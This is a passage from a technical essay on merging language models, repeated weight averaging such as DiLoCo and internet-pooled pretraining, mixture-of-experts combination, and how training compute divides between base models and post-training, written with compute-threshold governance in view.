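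Many of these pairs belong to Meta's Llama family and may share some training history. A finance experiment is a better test of merging unrelated models, because it transferred weights from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B to a small Llama model. The average score on three sets of questions rose from 0.32 to 0.34 after merging, and to 0.35 after fine-tuning.

If the method transferred general ability, a much stronger source model should help much more. Cui and colleagues tested this with the Malaysian model by varying the size of the source. These averages include the fine-tuning step:

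| Source model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, and no fine-tuning | 41.7% |
| 1 billion parameters | 45.9% |
| 8 billion parameters | 46.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 46.9% |

A source model no larger than the target produced about 80% of the improvement that the largest source did. Making the source 32 times as large added only one percentage point. Some of the gain comes from fine-tuning on Malaysian text, and the rest seems to come more from a helpful adjustment to the small model than from transferring most of the large model's abilities.

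Here a developer uses an existing large model to improve a small one, so someone must already have pretrained the large model. A group hoping to avoid large-scale pretraining would instead need to combine many small models into a strong one. Theus and colleagues can align vision transformers of different widths, but loss rose noticeably in blends close to the smaller model, and the blends that avoided this were weighted towards the larger one.

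### What a perfect merge could gain

Better alignment methods may appear. If they solved the alignment problem, an ensemble of the same models would be a reasonable benchmark for what merging could achieve. Successful merges of the wide image classifiers came close to matching the ensemble. The ResNet-20 experiment with different classes shows that the ensemble is not a strict upper limit, but matching it would be a good result for a method that compresses several models into one.

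*Pre-training under infinite compute* measured how much ensembles of separately pretrained language models can gain when data is limited. Each model trained on the same 200 million tokens of web text, with its own random starting weights and data order. The comparison was with a single model on the same data, after careful tuning to stop it from memorising the text. By fitting curves to the results, the study estimated the loss that each approach would reach with unlimited compute:

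| Approach | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|
| One model of ever-increasing size | 3.43 |
| An ever-increasing number of 300M models | 3.34 |
| The same, with settings chosen for large ensembles | 3.27 |

Ensembles perform better than single models, and three 300M models are enough to beat the limit for one model. This is the most favourable evidence for pooling separate pretraining runs. When text is scarce, training more models can be a better use of compute than training a larger one.

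The gain also has a limit. According to the study's fitted curve, one 300M model has a loss of about 3.60, and an unlimited number of them, with the same settings, would lower that loss by about 0.26, or 7%. Returns diminish much as they do in the theorem about averaging experts from one base, so ten models give roughly 90% of the possible gain.

The power law of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that a single run with ten times the compute and enough data would lower loss by about 11%. An ensemble of ten models would lower it by about 6.5% here. The figures come from different texts and settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that even a perfect merge of ten models would fall well short of one large run with plenty of fresh data.

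The study's best approach, which increases both the number of models and the size of each without limit, matches what standard training could achieve with 5.17 times as much text. The estimates start from a very small amount of text, but the study's fitted laws predict that the data saving would persist with more.

A group trying to avoid a compute threshold may have enough data to train each member's model on different text. The models would then learn different things, so combining them could help more. The closest test of this for general-purpose models is the random-split ensemble in Branch-Train-Merge, which did worse than a model trained in one ordinary run.

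Distillation, which trains a new model to imitate the predictions of existing ones, can already put most of an ensemble's gain into one model. *Pre-training under infinite compute* distilled an ensemble of eight models into a single 300M model, which kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size. The distilled model also did better than the estimated limit of what a single model trained in the ordinary way could reach by getting larger.

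A network the same size as each parent can therefore hold much of what several separately trained models have learned, at least at this small scale, but the right weights are hard to find. Distillation finds them through another training run, which takes more compute. Averaging skips that run and combines the parents' weights directly. For separately pretrained language models, no alignment method tested so far has made the averaged model better than its parents across a range of tasks.

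## Repeated averaging and mixtures of experts

Most of the merges described so far happen once, after the parent models finish training. Developers also average weights during pretraining, sometimes thousands of times, and they can combine experts by keeping some of each expert's layers side by side in a larger network. Some of these procedures pool compute much better than a single final average, which makes them harder cases for the governance argument.

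### Averaging checkpoints of one run

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights that the developer saves during training. Averaging the last few checkpoints of a run often gives a better model than the latest checkpoint alone. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each training step. A high rate makes fast progress, but the weights keep jumping from one side of a valley in the loss to the other. Developers usually lower the rate towards the end of training so that the weights settle near the valley floor. Averaging checkpoints from both sides of the valley also gives weights near the floor.

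Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, work out how close the resemblance is. Suppose a run with a constant learning rate saves four checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃, and the changes between them are u₁, u₂ and u₃. Then

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃) / 4 = θ₀ + ¾u₁ + ½u₂ + ¼u₃

Three of the four checkpoints contain u₁, but only the last contains u₃. Averaging therefore shrinks the later changes most, much as a steadily falling learning rate would. Giving the checkpoints unequal weights imitates other schedules. The match is only approximate, because a run that had lowered its learning rate would have computed its later updates from different parameter values.

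In *Extra-Merge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found signs of this jumping in a small GPT-2 model. The midpoint between two consecutive checkpoints had a lower loss than either. In models with up to 2 billion parameters, when they averaged eight checkpoints at a time, the successive averages moved along a nearly straight line. They then extended the line a little, testing the loss as they went, and reached a lower loss without another training step.

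Averaging can bring large gains over a run that has not yet lowered its learning rate. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments at ByteDance on models with up to 200 billion parameters. In a model with 100 billion parameters, 10 billion of them active for each token, averaging raised the score on a coding test from 54.3 to 61.6.

A fairer comparison is with a model that has finished training normally. The ByteDance researchers split a smaller run after 1.4 trillion tokens and trained both branches for another 250 billion, one with a falling learning rate and one with a constant rate. By the end, averaged checkpoints from the constant-rate branch did about as well as the falling-rate branch. A developer can therefore estimate how good a finished model would be without a separate run at a falling rate, which in this case would add about 18% to the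 tokens already used.

Tian and colleagues found a small advantage for averaging. They started from a 16.3-billion-parameter model already trained on 10.2 trillion tokens and trained each branch on another 400 billion. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, compared with 62.67 for the best model from the branch with a falling learning rate.

Even checkpoints from the same run can be too far apart to average. Early in training, after 204 billion tokens, the ByteDance researchers made a model worse by averaging checkpoints 16 billion or more tokens apart. The problem faded as the weights stabilised.

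Averaging checkpoints from a single run adds no compute from outside that run. Each checkpoint already includes the training of the ones before it, so averaging ten checkpoints from a run that has used 10²⁴ FLOP gives a model with a lineage compute of 10²⁴ FLOP, not 10²⁵. Checkpoint averaging shows that merging can also happen during pretraining, but it doesn't let developers add together the compute of separate runs.

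### One round of DiLoCo

Large training runs combine the work of thousands of processors. In data-parallel training, several copies of a model each compute a gradient from a different share of the data. The copies then average their gradients and take the same step. With plain gradient descent, this gives exactly the same weights as letting each copy take its own step and then averaging the copies' weights. Ordinary pretraining is therefore closely related to merging the copies after every step.

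Exchanging gradients at every step requires very fast connections. Local SGD, an older method named after stochastic gradient descent, reduces the traffic by letting each copy take several steps before averaging. DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a version that Google researchers developed for language models. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, describe the procedure:

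1. Every site receives a copy of the same shared weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, for 30 steps in most of their experiments.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved from the shared weights, and the sites average these changes.
4. An outer update applies the average change to the shared weights.
5. Every site replaces its copy with the updated weights, and the next round begins.

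The changes in step 3 are task vectors measured from the latest shared weights. If a shared weight is 1.00 and two sites finish the round at 1.20 and 1.10, the average change is 0.15. With an outer learning rate of 1 and no momentum, the new shared weight is 1.15, the plain average of the two sites' values. DiLoCo usually adds momentum, which continues part of the movement from earlier rounds. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, which describes a later version, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) say that momentum gives much better models than plain averaging.

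DiLoCo can start from random weights, even though weight averaging in Branch-Train-Merge failed without a seed phase. Branch-Train-Merge trained its copies separately until the end, whereas DiLoCo averages its copies after a few dozen steps, before their weights have had much time to become incompatible. All copies then start the next round from that average.

Repeated averaging also avoids the problem with adding up experts' progress. In the earlier one-weight example, summing eight experts' changes overshot the valley. DiLoCo's sites instead take a modest step together, then measure the slope again from the merged weights. These steps add up over the rounds, so the final model can end up very far from where it started.

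### How close it comes to ordinary training

Charles and colleagues compared DiLoCo with ordinary data-parallel training, using the same model size and number of tokens for both. The table gives the loss of the ordinary model and the percentage by which DiLoCo's loss was higher or lower:

| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 2 sites | 4 sites | 8 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
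| 550M | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10B | 2.090 | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not reported |

Splitting the work across sites hurt performance less as the models grew. With two sites, DiLoCo did slightly better than ordinary training at the larger sizes. Averaging across sites probably does not explain that advantage, because DiLoCo with a single site, which keeps the outer update but has nothing to average, reached the same loss as the two-site version at 10 billion parameters. The outer momentum seems to improve training on its own.

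A small percentage increase in loss can be equivalent to losing a fair amount of compute. The study's fitted laws imply that loss is proportional to compute to the power of about −0.05, close to what Kaplan and colleagues found. The eight-site penalty of 1.1% at 2.4 billion parameters is therefore equivalent to losing about a fifth of the compute, compared with about four fifths for the uniform average in Branch-Train-Merge. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data and the Branch-Train-Merge branches had specialised, but the difference is large enough to suggest that how often models are averaged matters a great deal.

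The same laws give a rough estimate of the value of adding sites. According to Charles and colleagues, when the total number of tokens is fixed, loss rises as the number of sites to the power of 0.0116, or about 0.8% per doubling. If a group doubled its sites and each new site brought as much compute as each old one, this penalty would reduce the benefit from twice the original compute to the equivalent of about 1.7 times. The fit covers at most eight sites and assumes the same penalty at every model size, so it may be too pessimistic for large models. Even so, the gains from adding sites come much closer to adding up under this fit than under the A/k law for a single merge, where extra experts soon stop helping.

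Sites can also average less often. Charles and colleagues tried intervals of up to 300 steps. Averaging after every step gave the highest loss. Among the longer intervals, loss rose with the length of the interval, but less so in larger models. They estimated that keeping the processors computing half the time for a 10-billion-parameter model takes a connection between sites of about 105 gigabits per second with ordinary training, and about 0.5 with DiLoCo at an interval of 300 steps.

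In earlier versions of DiLoCo, a slow or broken site could hold up all the others. Douillard and colleagues avoided this by letting each site keep training while a central program collects pieces of its weights, averages whatever has arrived and sends the results back. They trained a 5-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens across eight sites. It averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

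In a simulation of the hardware failures of a system with 1.2 million chips, the scores were 69.8 and 69.7. The decoupled system spent 88% of its time on useful work, and the ordinary system spent 58%. Averaging at intervals is therefore attractive to large developers as well as to groups without a data centre.

### Pretraining over the internet

Several groups have used related methods to pretrain models on computers that communicate over the internet. The largest of these models whose training compute can be estimated from published details is Covenant-72B, which was trained from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). By the usual formula, its training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly four fifths of the compute used to train Chinchilla.

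Any group with suitable hardware could join or leave during the run. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, and each round averaged the work of about 17 of them. A round had three stages:

1. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes.
2. It compressed its weight changes by a factor of more than 146 and uploaded them. It saved what the compression had left out, so that later rounds could include it.
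3. A validator program tested whether participants' changes lowered the loss and chose up to 20 contributions. Everyone downloaded these and applied their average.

Communication took only about 70 seconds per round. For most of the run, the outer learning rate was 1 with no outer momentum, so each round was a plain average of models with a shared base, apart from the compression and some rescaling of unusually large contributions. Between averages, each participant processed about 12 million tokens, or 0.001% of the total. After more than 3,600 rounds, progress began to level off, and Lidin and colleagues reduced the outer rate to 0.65.

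They also tested Covenant-72B alongside two earlier internet-trained models, INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, and several from ordinary data centres. The compute figures below come from the formula, and the scores are averages over seven tests of knowledge and everyday reasoning:

| Model | Trained over | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10B | 1T | 6.0 × 10²² | 57.7 |
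| Consilience | Internet | 40B | 1.2T | 2.9 × 10²³ | 49.0 |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72B | 1.1T | 4.8 × 10²³ | 69.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | Data centre | 7B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²² | 61.3 |
| K2 | Data centre | 65B | 1.4T | 5.5 × 10²³ | 69.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 70B | 2T | 8.4 × 10²³ | 71.3 |

Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with slightly less compute, and came within two points of Llama 2 70B with a little over half the compute. Lidin and colleagues caution that the models differ in data and training recipes. Covenant-72B, for example, finished with a short phase on higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Both comparison models are fairly old, and better data alone could account for a few points. The table is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size, but it can't show how much compute the method wastes, and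 Google's controlled experiments are better for measuring that.

Pooling compute does not guarantee a good model. Consilience used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and scored lower. Its developers used a different method, which sends compressed updates at every step, so its low score is weak evidence about how well DiLoCo works.

Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which are data-centre processors, to hold and train a copy of the whole model. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) describe a run that mostly used consumer graphics cards. They divided an 8.6-billion-parameter model into seven stages, each a few layers deep, and gave each contributor one stage. Text passed from one contributor's machine to the next over the internet. Contributors with the same stage kept their weights close together by averaging a small fraction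 of the weights at a time, in the background.

The resulting model, Pluralis-8B, was trained on 500 billion tokens over 40 days, using about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP. About 330 contributor nodes took part, joining 669 times and leaving 607 times. The model's training loss stayed close to that of a reference run in a data centre. The pooled hardware processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as data-centre processors would have. In tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training worsened when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

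0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, may have completed a larger run than any of these. It says it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025 over ordinary 1-gigabit connections. A parameter count alone is weak evidence of compute or quality, since a large model can be trained on very few tokens. In the same announcement, the company said that it had begun to retrain the model in public and would release the weights and benchmark results.

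### Why this breaks the "only fine-tuning" claim

Repeated averaging satisfies premise 1, that the models must share a base, because every round starts from identical weights. Yet it is a counterexample to the conclusion that developers cannot combine many small contributions into one large pretraining run. A participant that stayed for the whole Covenant-72B run would have supplied about 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, and the finished model combines the work of all the participants.

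Premise 3 fails when averaging is repeated. Each round adds only a small change to its base, as the premise says, but the next base includes that change. After thousands of rounds, almost everything the model has learned has passed through an average. The first base, which all the copies share, may be random weights with no ability.

Developers who train models separately and merge them only at the end still face the barriers and losses described earlier. To pool pretraining with DiLoCo, they have to agree on an architecture and a way of dividing text into tokens before they begin, then exchange weights throughout the run. Such a group resembles one developer with ten sites more than ten independent developers. Whether it would count as one developer under legal thresholds is a separate question.

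It isn't clear how rarely such a group could average its models. The longest interval that Charles and colleagues tested was 300 steps, while the branches in Branch-Train-Merge trained separately for half of the run, which would be 50,000 steps in a run of 100,000. Experiments with intervals between these two would show whether a few dozen averages are enough or whether pooling takes thousands.

Like a single merge, repeated averaging leaves the model's capacity fixed, so the Covenant-72B participants had to train a full-size model from the start.

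### Keeping the experts' layers side by side

A mixture-of-experts model can grow when developers combine their work. Each of its feed-forward layers comes in several versions, and a small component called a router chooses which ones process each token. Researchers call these versions experts, but they also use that word for whole fine-tuned models, so the versions are called blocks here. Because only one or two blocks process each token, the total number of parameters can grow much faster than the compute needed per token.

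Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, used this design to turn separately trained models into one network:

1. They made three copies of Llama 2 7B and continued pretraining each on a different subject. The mathematics copy trained on 201 billion tokens, the code copy on 210 billion and the Wikipedia copy on 42 billion.
2. They built a larger network from the three copies and the original model. Each layer kept all four feed-forward blocks, while the attention layers, embeddings and other remaining weights were plain averages.
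3. They added new routers, which chose two blocks for each token, and trained the whole network on all the subjects together for another 80 billion tokens.

For an input x, a feed-forward layer in the combined network computes

output = g₁(x) × block₁(x) + g₂(x) × block₂(x) + g₃(x) × block₃(x) + g₄(x) × block₄(x)

Here g₁ to g₄ are the router's weights for the four blocks, and two of them are zero for any given token. The network has about 19.7 billion parameters in total, nearly three times as many as any of its parents, and uses about 11.1 billion of them per token. These are the average scores over tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning:

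| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, the seed | 40.7 |
| Branch-Train-Merge with the same experts, two chosen per input | 43.4 |
| One 7B model trained further on all the same data | 44.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 47.9 |

A larger network might do better simply because of its size, so the most useful comparison is with a network of the same shape. Sukhbaatar and colleagues built one by copying the seed's feed-forward blocks four times and training everything together from the beginning, a method called sparse upcycling. It scored 47.3 after 1,007 GPU-days, while Branch-Train-MiX scored 47.9 after 926. Branch-Train-MiX processed 533 billion tokens with similar compute, compared with 252 billion for sparse upcycling, because training the copies separately was more efficient.

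Separate training can therefore replace most of the joint training at this stage. The final joint phase still took 23% of the Branch-Train-MiX compute, and it seems to have mainly trained the routers and repaired the averaged layers. In a shorter test, freezing the feed-forward blocks during this phase made no difference to the average score, which suggests that they needed no further training.

The blocks had to be kept intact. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried cutting each block into pieces and building new blocks that contained a piece from every subject. After the same short period of joint training, this version had an average score of 22.2, compared with 34.7 for the version with intact blocks. The mixture works largely because it avoids merging the layers where most of the specialised learning takes place.

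The method still relies on a strong common seed. Without one, the symmetries that ruin naive merges would also ruin the averaged attention layers. The separate blocks also need a common seed because they read from and write to the same residual stream, so they have to use the same coordinates. Llama 2 7B had trained on 2 trillion tokens before the copies split, so the mathematics copy shared about 91% of its training tokens with the others. The experiment doesn't show whether a brief seed phase would be enough.

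FlexOlmo, a 2025 design from the Allen Institute for AI, goes further by avoiding both averaging and joint training. It is meant for organisations that want to contribute to a model without handing over their data. Each organisation freezes a copy of the same public model, then trains a new feed-forward block alongside the public one, as well as its own part of the router. Because every new block is trained with the same frozen model, blocks from organisations that never communicated can work in the same network. The shared attention layers never change, so they don't need to be averaged. However, every contribution has to fit around a public model that someone has already pretrained.

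Both designs overcome the fixed-capacity limit by giving each contributor its own share of the parameters. They do much less to undermine the claim that general ability comes from the base model, since both start with a fully pretrained model and add knowledge of particular subjects.

A coordinated group can both grow the model and pool its pretraining. Douillard and colleagues also used eight sites to train a mixture-of-experts model by repeated averaging, with 2.8 billion parameters active per token and 170 billion tokens of data. Each site could balance the load among the expert blocks only on its own data, which could have caused problems when the weights were averaged. Even so, the model's average text score was 67.9, compared with 68.4 for ordinary training.

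## How training compute divides between base and fine-tuning

Premise 2 of the governance argument is that a base model accounts for most of the compute and most of the general ability in each expert made from it. The compute claim holds by a wide margin for the experts in most published merges. It is less certain for some recent commercial models, whose developers put much more compute into training after pretraining.

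### One base and nine experts

Qwen2.5-7B is one of the bases that Wang and colleagues used in their study of merging. It has about 7.6 billion parameters, and Alibaba pretrained it on about 18 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives

6 × 7.6 × 10⁹ × 1.8 × 10¹³ ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP

Wang and colleagues trained the biology, chemistry and physics experts on 20,000 worked solutions each and the code expert on 82,000. They divided about 93,700 mathematics problems among the other five experts. Each expert trained on its data twice, with a limit of 16,384 tokens per example. If the average example had 5,000 tokens, a plausible length for a solution written by DeepSeek-R1, the biology expert trained on 200 million tokens over the two passes, which took about 9.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

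| | Examples | FLOP at 5,000 tokens each | Share of the base's compute | Share if every example reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology expert | 20,000 | 9.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.004% |
| Code expert | 82,000 | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.005% | 0.015% |
| All nine experts | 235,700 | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 0.013% | 0.043% |

Even with the assumed length set to its limit, training all nine experts took less than 1/2,000 of the compute used to train the base model.

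These figures leave out the compute used to produce the training data. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion parameters per token, and generating each token takes about two operations per parameter. Writing all the solutions therefore took about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly as much as training the nine experts on them. Training DeepSeek-R1 itself took far more, and the experts benefited from that training by imitating the model's solutions. In a larger example from Epoch AI, generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining the model.

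### Total compute and lineage compute

Write B for the base's compute, F for the compute used to fine-tune one expert, and k for the number of experts. Then

total compute = B + kF

lineage compute = B + F

Total compute covers everything that went into the merge, with the shared base counted once. Lineage compute is what a single expert received between its random start and the merge. When the two are nearly equal, merging pools almost nothing beyond what one expert already had. With eight experts, the figures are:

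| F/B | Base's share of one expert's lineage | Lineage compute as a share of the total | Total as a multiple of lineage compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 99.93% | 1.0007 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 61% | 1.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 22% | 4.5 |

All of the Qwen experts fall near or below the smallest ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, the base supplies 91% of the compute in each expert, so premise 2 holds for every expert. But the eight rounds of fine-tuning together make up 44% of the merge's total compute, so the base does not dominate the merge as it does each expert.

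For developers who share only part of pretraining, it is easier to start from the total. Suppose they spend a fraction s of it on the seed phase and divide the rest equally among k branches. Then

lineage compute / total compute = s + (1 − s)/k

In the main Branch-Train-Merge experiments, half of the training was shared and the rest was divided equally among eight branches. Each branch's lineage, meaning the shared training plus the branch's own, was therefore 0.5 + 0.5/8, or 56% of the total. With eight branches, sharing 10% would lower that to 21%, and sharing 1% would lower it to 13%. Averaging worked best in those experiments when 60–70% of the training was shared, which would make each lineage 65–74% of the total.

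The ratio of a single lineage's compute to the total never falls below s, the shared fraction of the total, however many branches are added. If half of the total is shared, for example, the total stays below twice the compute of a single lineage. Pooling many times the compute of one lineage therefore requires a short seed phase, and the evidence for averaging language models is weakest when that phase is short.

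### How large post-training has become

Post-training covers everything a developer does to a model after pretraining. Much of its recent growth comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the successful ones more likely. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) counts the compute for generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. Generating each token once and training on it once takes about eight operations per parameter per token, compared with six for training alone, excluding any scoring by another model.

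When legislators drafted the EU's AI Act, pretraining took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably used less than 10% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, its likely base model. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, the figure was about 20%. Epoch AI also estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year.

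At that pace, reasoning training would catch up with pretraining in well under a year. Growth that fast cannot last once reinforcement learning occupies a large part of a developer's hardware, so the trend is a poor basis for predicting today's share. The trend did change how OpenAI used its compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to OpenAI's concentration on post-training a smaller model.

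The clearest exception to premise 2 is Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Cursor built it on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), Cursor vice president Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base, which makes F/B about 3. If a developer merged eight such experts, lineage compute would be 16% of the total, and the base would account for 4%.

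According to Rush in *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's share of the training compute included continued pretraining on a data mix that emphasised code, followed by large-scale reinforcement learning.

A share of compute can also mean either a share of operations (FLOP) or a share of processor time. In a comparison of research and training budgets, Epoch AI assumes that processors reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining but 5–20% in reinforcement learning, which involves generating text and so uses them less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, reinforcement learning that took half of the processor time would account for a third of the FLOP. If Robinson meant processor time, and all of Cursor's training ran at the lower efficiency, F/B would fall from 3 to about 1.5, so Cursor would still have used more compute than the base model's developer.

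Composer 2's ratio may not be typical, because it is a specialised model built on another developer's base model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, still describes pretraining as highly compute-intensive and post-training as moderately so.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes a small experiment that suggests why the balance has shifted. It divided fixed compute budgets between pretraining and reinforcement learning. For a 20-million-parameter model, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew, because further pretraining brought diminishing returns. The model's size stayed fixed, but a developer with a larger budget can also pretrain a larger model, which would make more pretraining worthwhile.

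### Merging experts trained by reinforcement learning

As post-training grows, it matters more whether developers can divide it among several expert models and merge the results. Three studies show how much of the experts' improvement remains after merging.

- Yue, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay, Don't Resample*, trained three experts from a version of Qwen3-4B, one each for mathematics with a code tool, searching Wikipedia and querying databases.
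- Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models*, merged three existing agents made from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They specialised in coding, using tools and remembering long documents.
- Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, trained experts in mathematics, science, coding, following instructions and office tasks, using two Qwen3 models as bases.

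The specialists' scores below are averages across the models, each tested only in its own field. The last column shows how much of their improvement over the starting model remained after merging.

| Experts | Merging method | Starting model | Specialists | Merge | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three on Qwen3-4B | Plain average | 28.2 | 59.3 | 46.1 | 58% |
| Three on Qwen3-4B | TIES | 28.2 | 59.3 | 56.8 | 92% |
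| Three on Qwen2.5-7B | Task arithmetic | 48.7 | 64.4 | 58.3 | 61% |
| Three on Qwen2.5-7B | RAM+ | 48.7 | 64.4 | 66.6 | 113% |
| Five on Qwen3-4B | Task arithmetic | 57.0 | 63.9 | 63.7 | 97% |
| Five on Qwen3-8B | Task arithmetic | 42.0 | 53.8 | 53.7 | 99% |

Reinforcement learning can make experts unusually easy to dilute when merged. Of the three agents Yuan and colleagues examined, the coding agent differed from its base in only 3.2% of its weights, and the other two in 46% and 54%. Their method, RAM, averages only the weights that several experts changed and keeps all other changes at full strength. RAM+ also enlarges changes unique to one expert by up to 20%.

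Wu and colleagues reduced dilution more simply, by adding the five task vectors together at 0.6 of their full strength, three times the strength used in a plain average. On a test of following instructions, the merges kept 57% and 66% of the specialists' gains, close to that factor of 0.6. The instruction-following expert's weight changes were almost at right angles to those of the other experts, so those experts added little to this skill. The weight changes for mathematics, science and coding were partly aligned and reinforced one another. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the smaller merged model scored 61.6%, compared with 58.4% for the mathematics specialist.

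Some of the experts' progress therefore added up. In the earlier one-weight example, the eight experts' changes were large and all pointed roughly the same way, so summing them overshot badly. The changes here were probably small enough, and different enough in direction, to avoid most of that overshoot.

Wu and colleagues also trained one model on all five fields together, which comes close to an equal-compute test for this stage. On the smaller base, joint training scored 62.3 after 3,042 GPU-hours, and the merge scored 63.7 after 5,220 GPU-hours of expert training. On the larger base, joint training scored 54.6 after 3,138 GPU-hours, and the merge scored 53.7 after 4,670. Merging reached similar averages with 1.5 to 1.7 times the GPU time, but the experts could train without any communication between them.

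A smaller test gave a less favourable result on one measure. In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two Qwen3-8B specialists to use simulated apps, one on easier tasks and one on harder tasks. The merges completed 14.3% and 15.5% of 168 test tasks and a jointly trained model completed 16.1%, differences that could easily be due to chance. But when unfinished tasks earned partial credit, the joint model scored 0.54 and the merges about 0.45, a statistically significant gap. RAM+ had no clear advantage over TIES. McClendon trained low-rank adapters, which change largely the same weights in every expert and so leave few unique changes to protect. Each model had only about ten rounds of reinforcement learning and a single random seed.

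Large developers have used merging for this purpose too. *Introducing LongCat-Flash-Thinking* (2025) reports that the developers of this 560-billion-parameter reasoning model trained separate experts for science and mathematics, coding, and agentic tasks, then merged them. The developers of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 instead used distillation to combine their experts, according to Yue and colleagues.

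Distillation preserved uneven skills better than merging in the controlled comparisons. In the study by Wu and colleagues, the distilled 4B model scored 47.3 on the instruction-following test, compared with 41.0 for the merged model and 49.0 for the specialist. Distillation took an extra 741 GPU-hours, about 14% of the compute used to train the experts.

The experts in these academic experiments all used less compute than their base models. Yue and colleagues trained three experts in a total of about 532 H100 GPU-hours. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at the usual precision. Assuming the GPUs ran at 5–20% of that speed, training the experts took between 0.9 and 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3-4B on about 36 trillion tokens, which took about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, so the three experts added roughly 0.01–0.04% to that. Wu and colleagues used about ten times as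 many GPU-hours, which on similar hardware would still be less than 1% of pretraining.

The high survival rates in the table therefore apply to short reinforcement learning runs on a finished base model. If an expert's fine-tuning used about as much compute as its base (F/B near 1), its weights could move much further from the base, and longer fine-tuning has already made some merges worse.

### What the compute bought

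Post-training can improve a model's abilities far more than its share of compute suggests. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score rose from 48% to 77%, although the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Under the power law of Kaplan and colleagues, 10% more pretraining compute would lower the loss by only about 0.5%. Part of o1's improvement came from thinking for longer when answering, which uses compute that isn't counted as training.

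DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved even more sharply, with its AIME 2024 score rising from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, attributes 18 months of progress in OpenAI's flagship models to post-training on a single base, GPT-4o. By measures like these, premise 2 can be true of compute but not of ability.

However, R1-Zero's 71 points can't simply be divided into ten from the base and 61 from reinforcement learning, because the two stages depend on each other. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and a model with random weights would produce almost none. Rush reports that lowering Composer 2's pretraining loss improved its later reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, models with small budgets did worse when they switched to reinforcement learning early, because the extra practice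 didn't make up for a weaker base.

Wu and colleagues tested what the base model contributes by allowing several attempts at each AIME problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. With one attempt, their merged, jointly trained and distilled 4B models beat the base by 4.5 to 6.9 percentage points. The lead shrank with more attempts, and with 32 none of the three was distinguishable from the base. Post-training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but had not measurably increased the range of problems it could solve.

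This is the best support for premise 2's claim about ability, because merging several experts did not extend that range either. But the test covers two editions of one competition and short training runs on a small model that had already been post-trained. It can't show what happens when reinforcement learning uses more compute than pretraining.

Greater reliability can matter as much as a wider range of skills. If errors are independent and the agent cannot correct them, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. Merged post-training could therefore make a large practical difference even if the base model still determines which steps are possible.

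## What this means for evading compute thresholds

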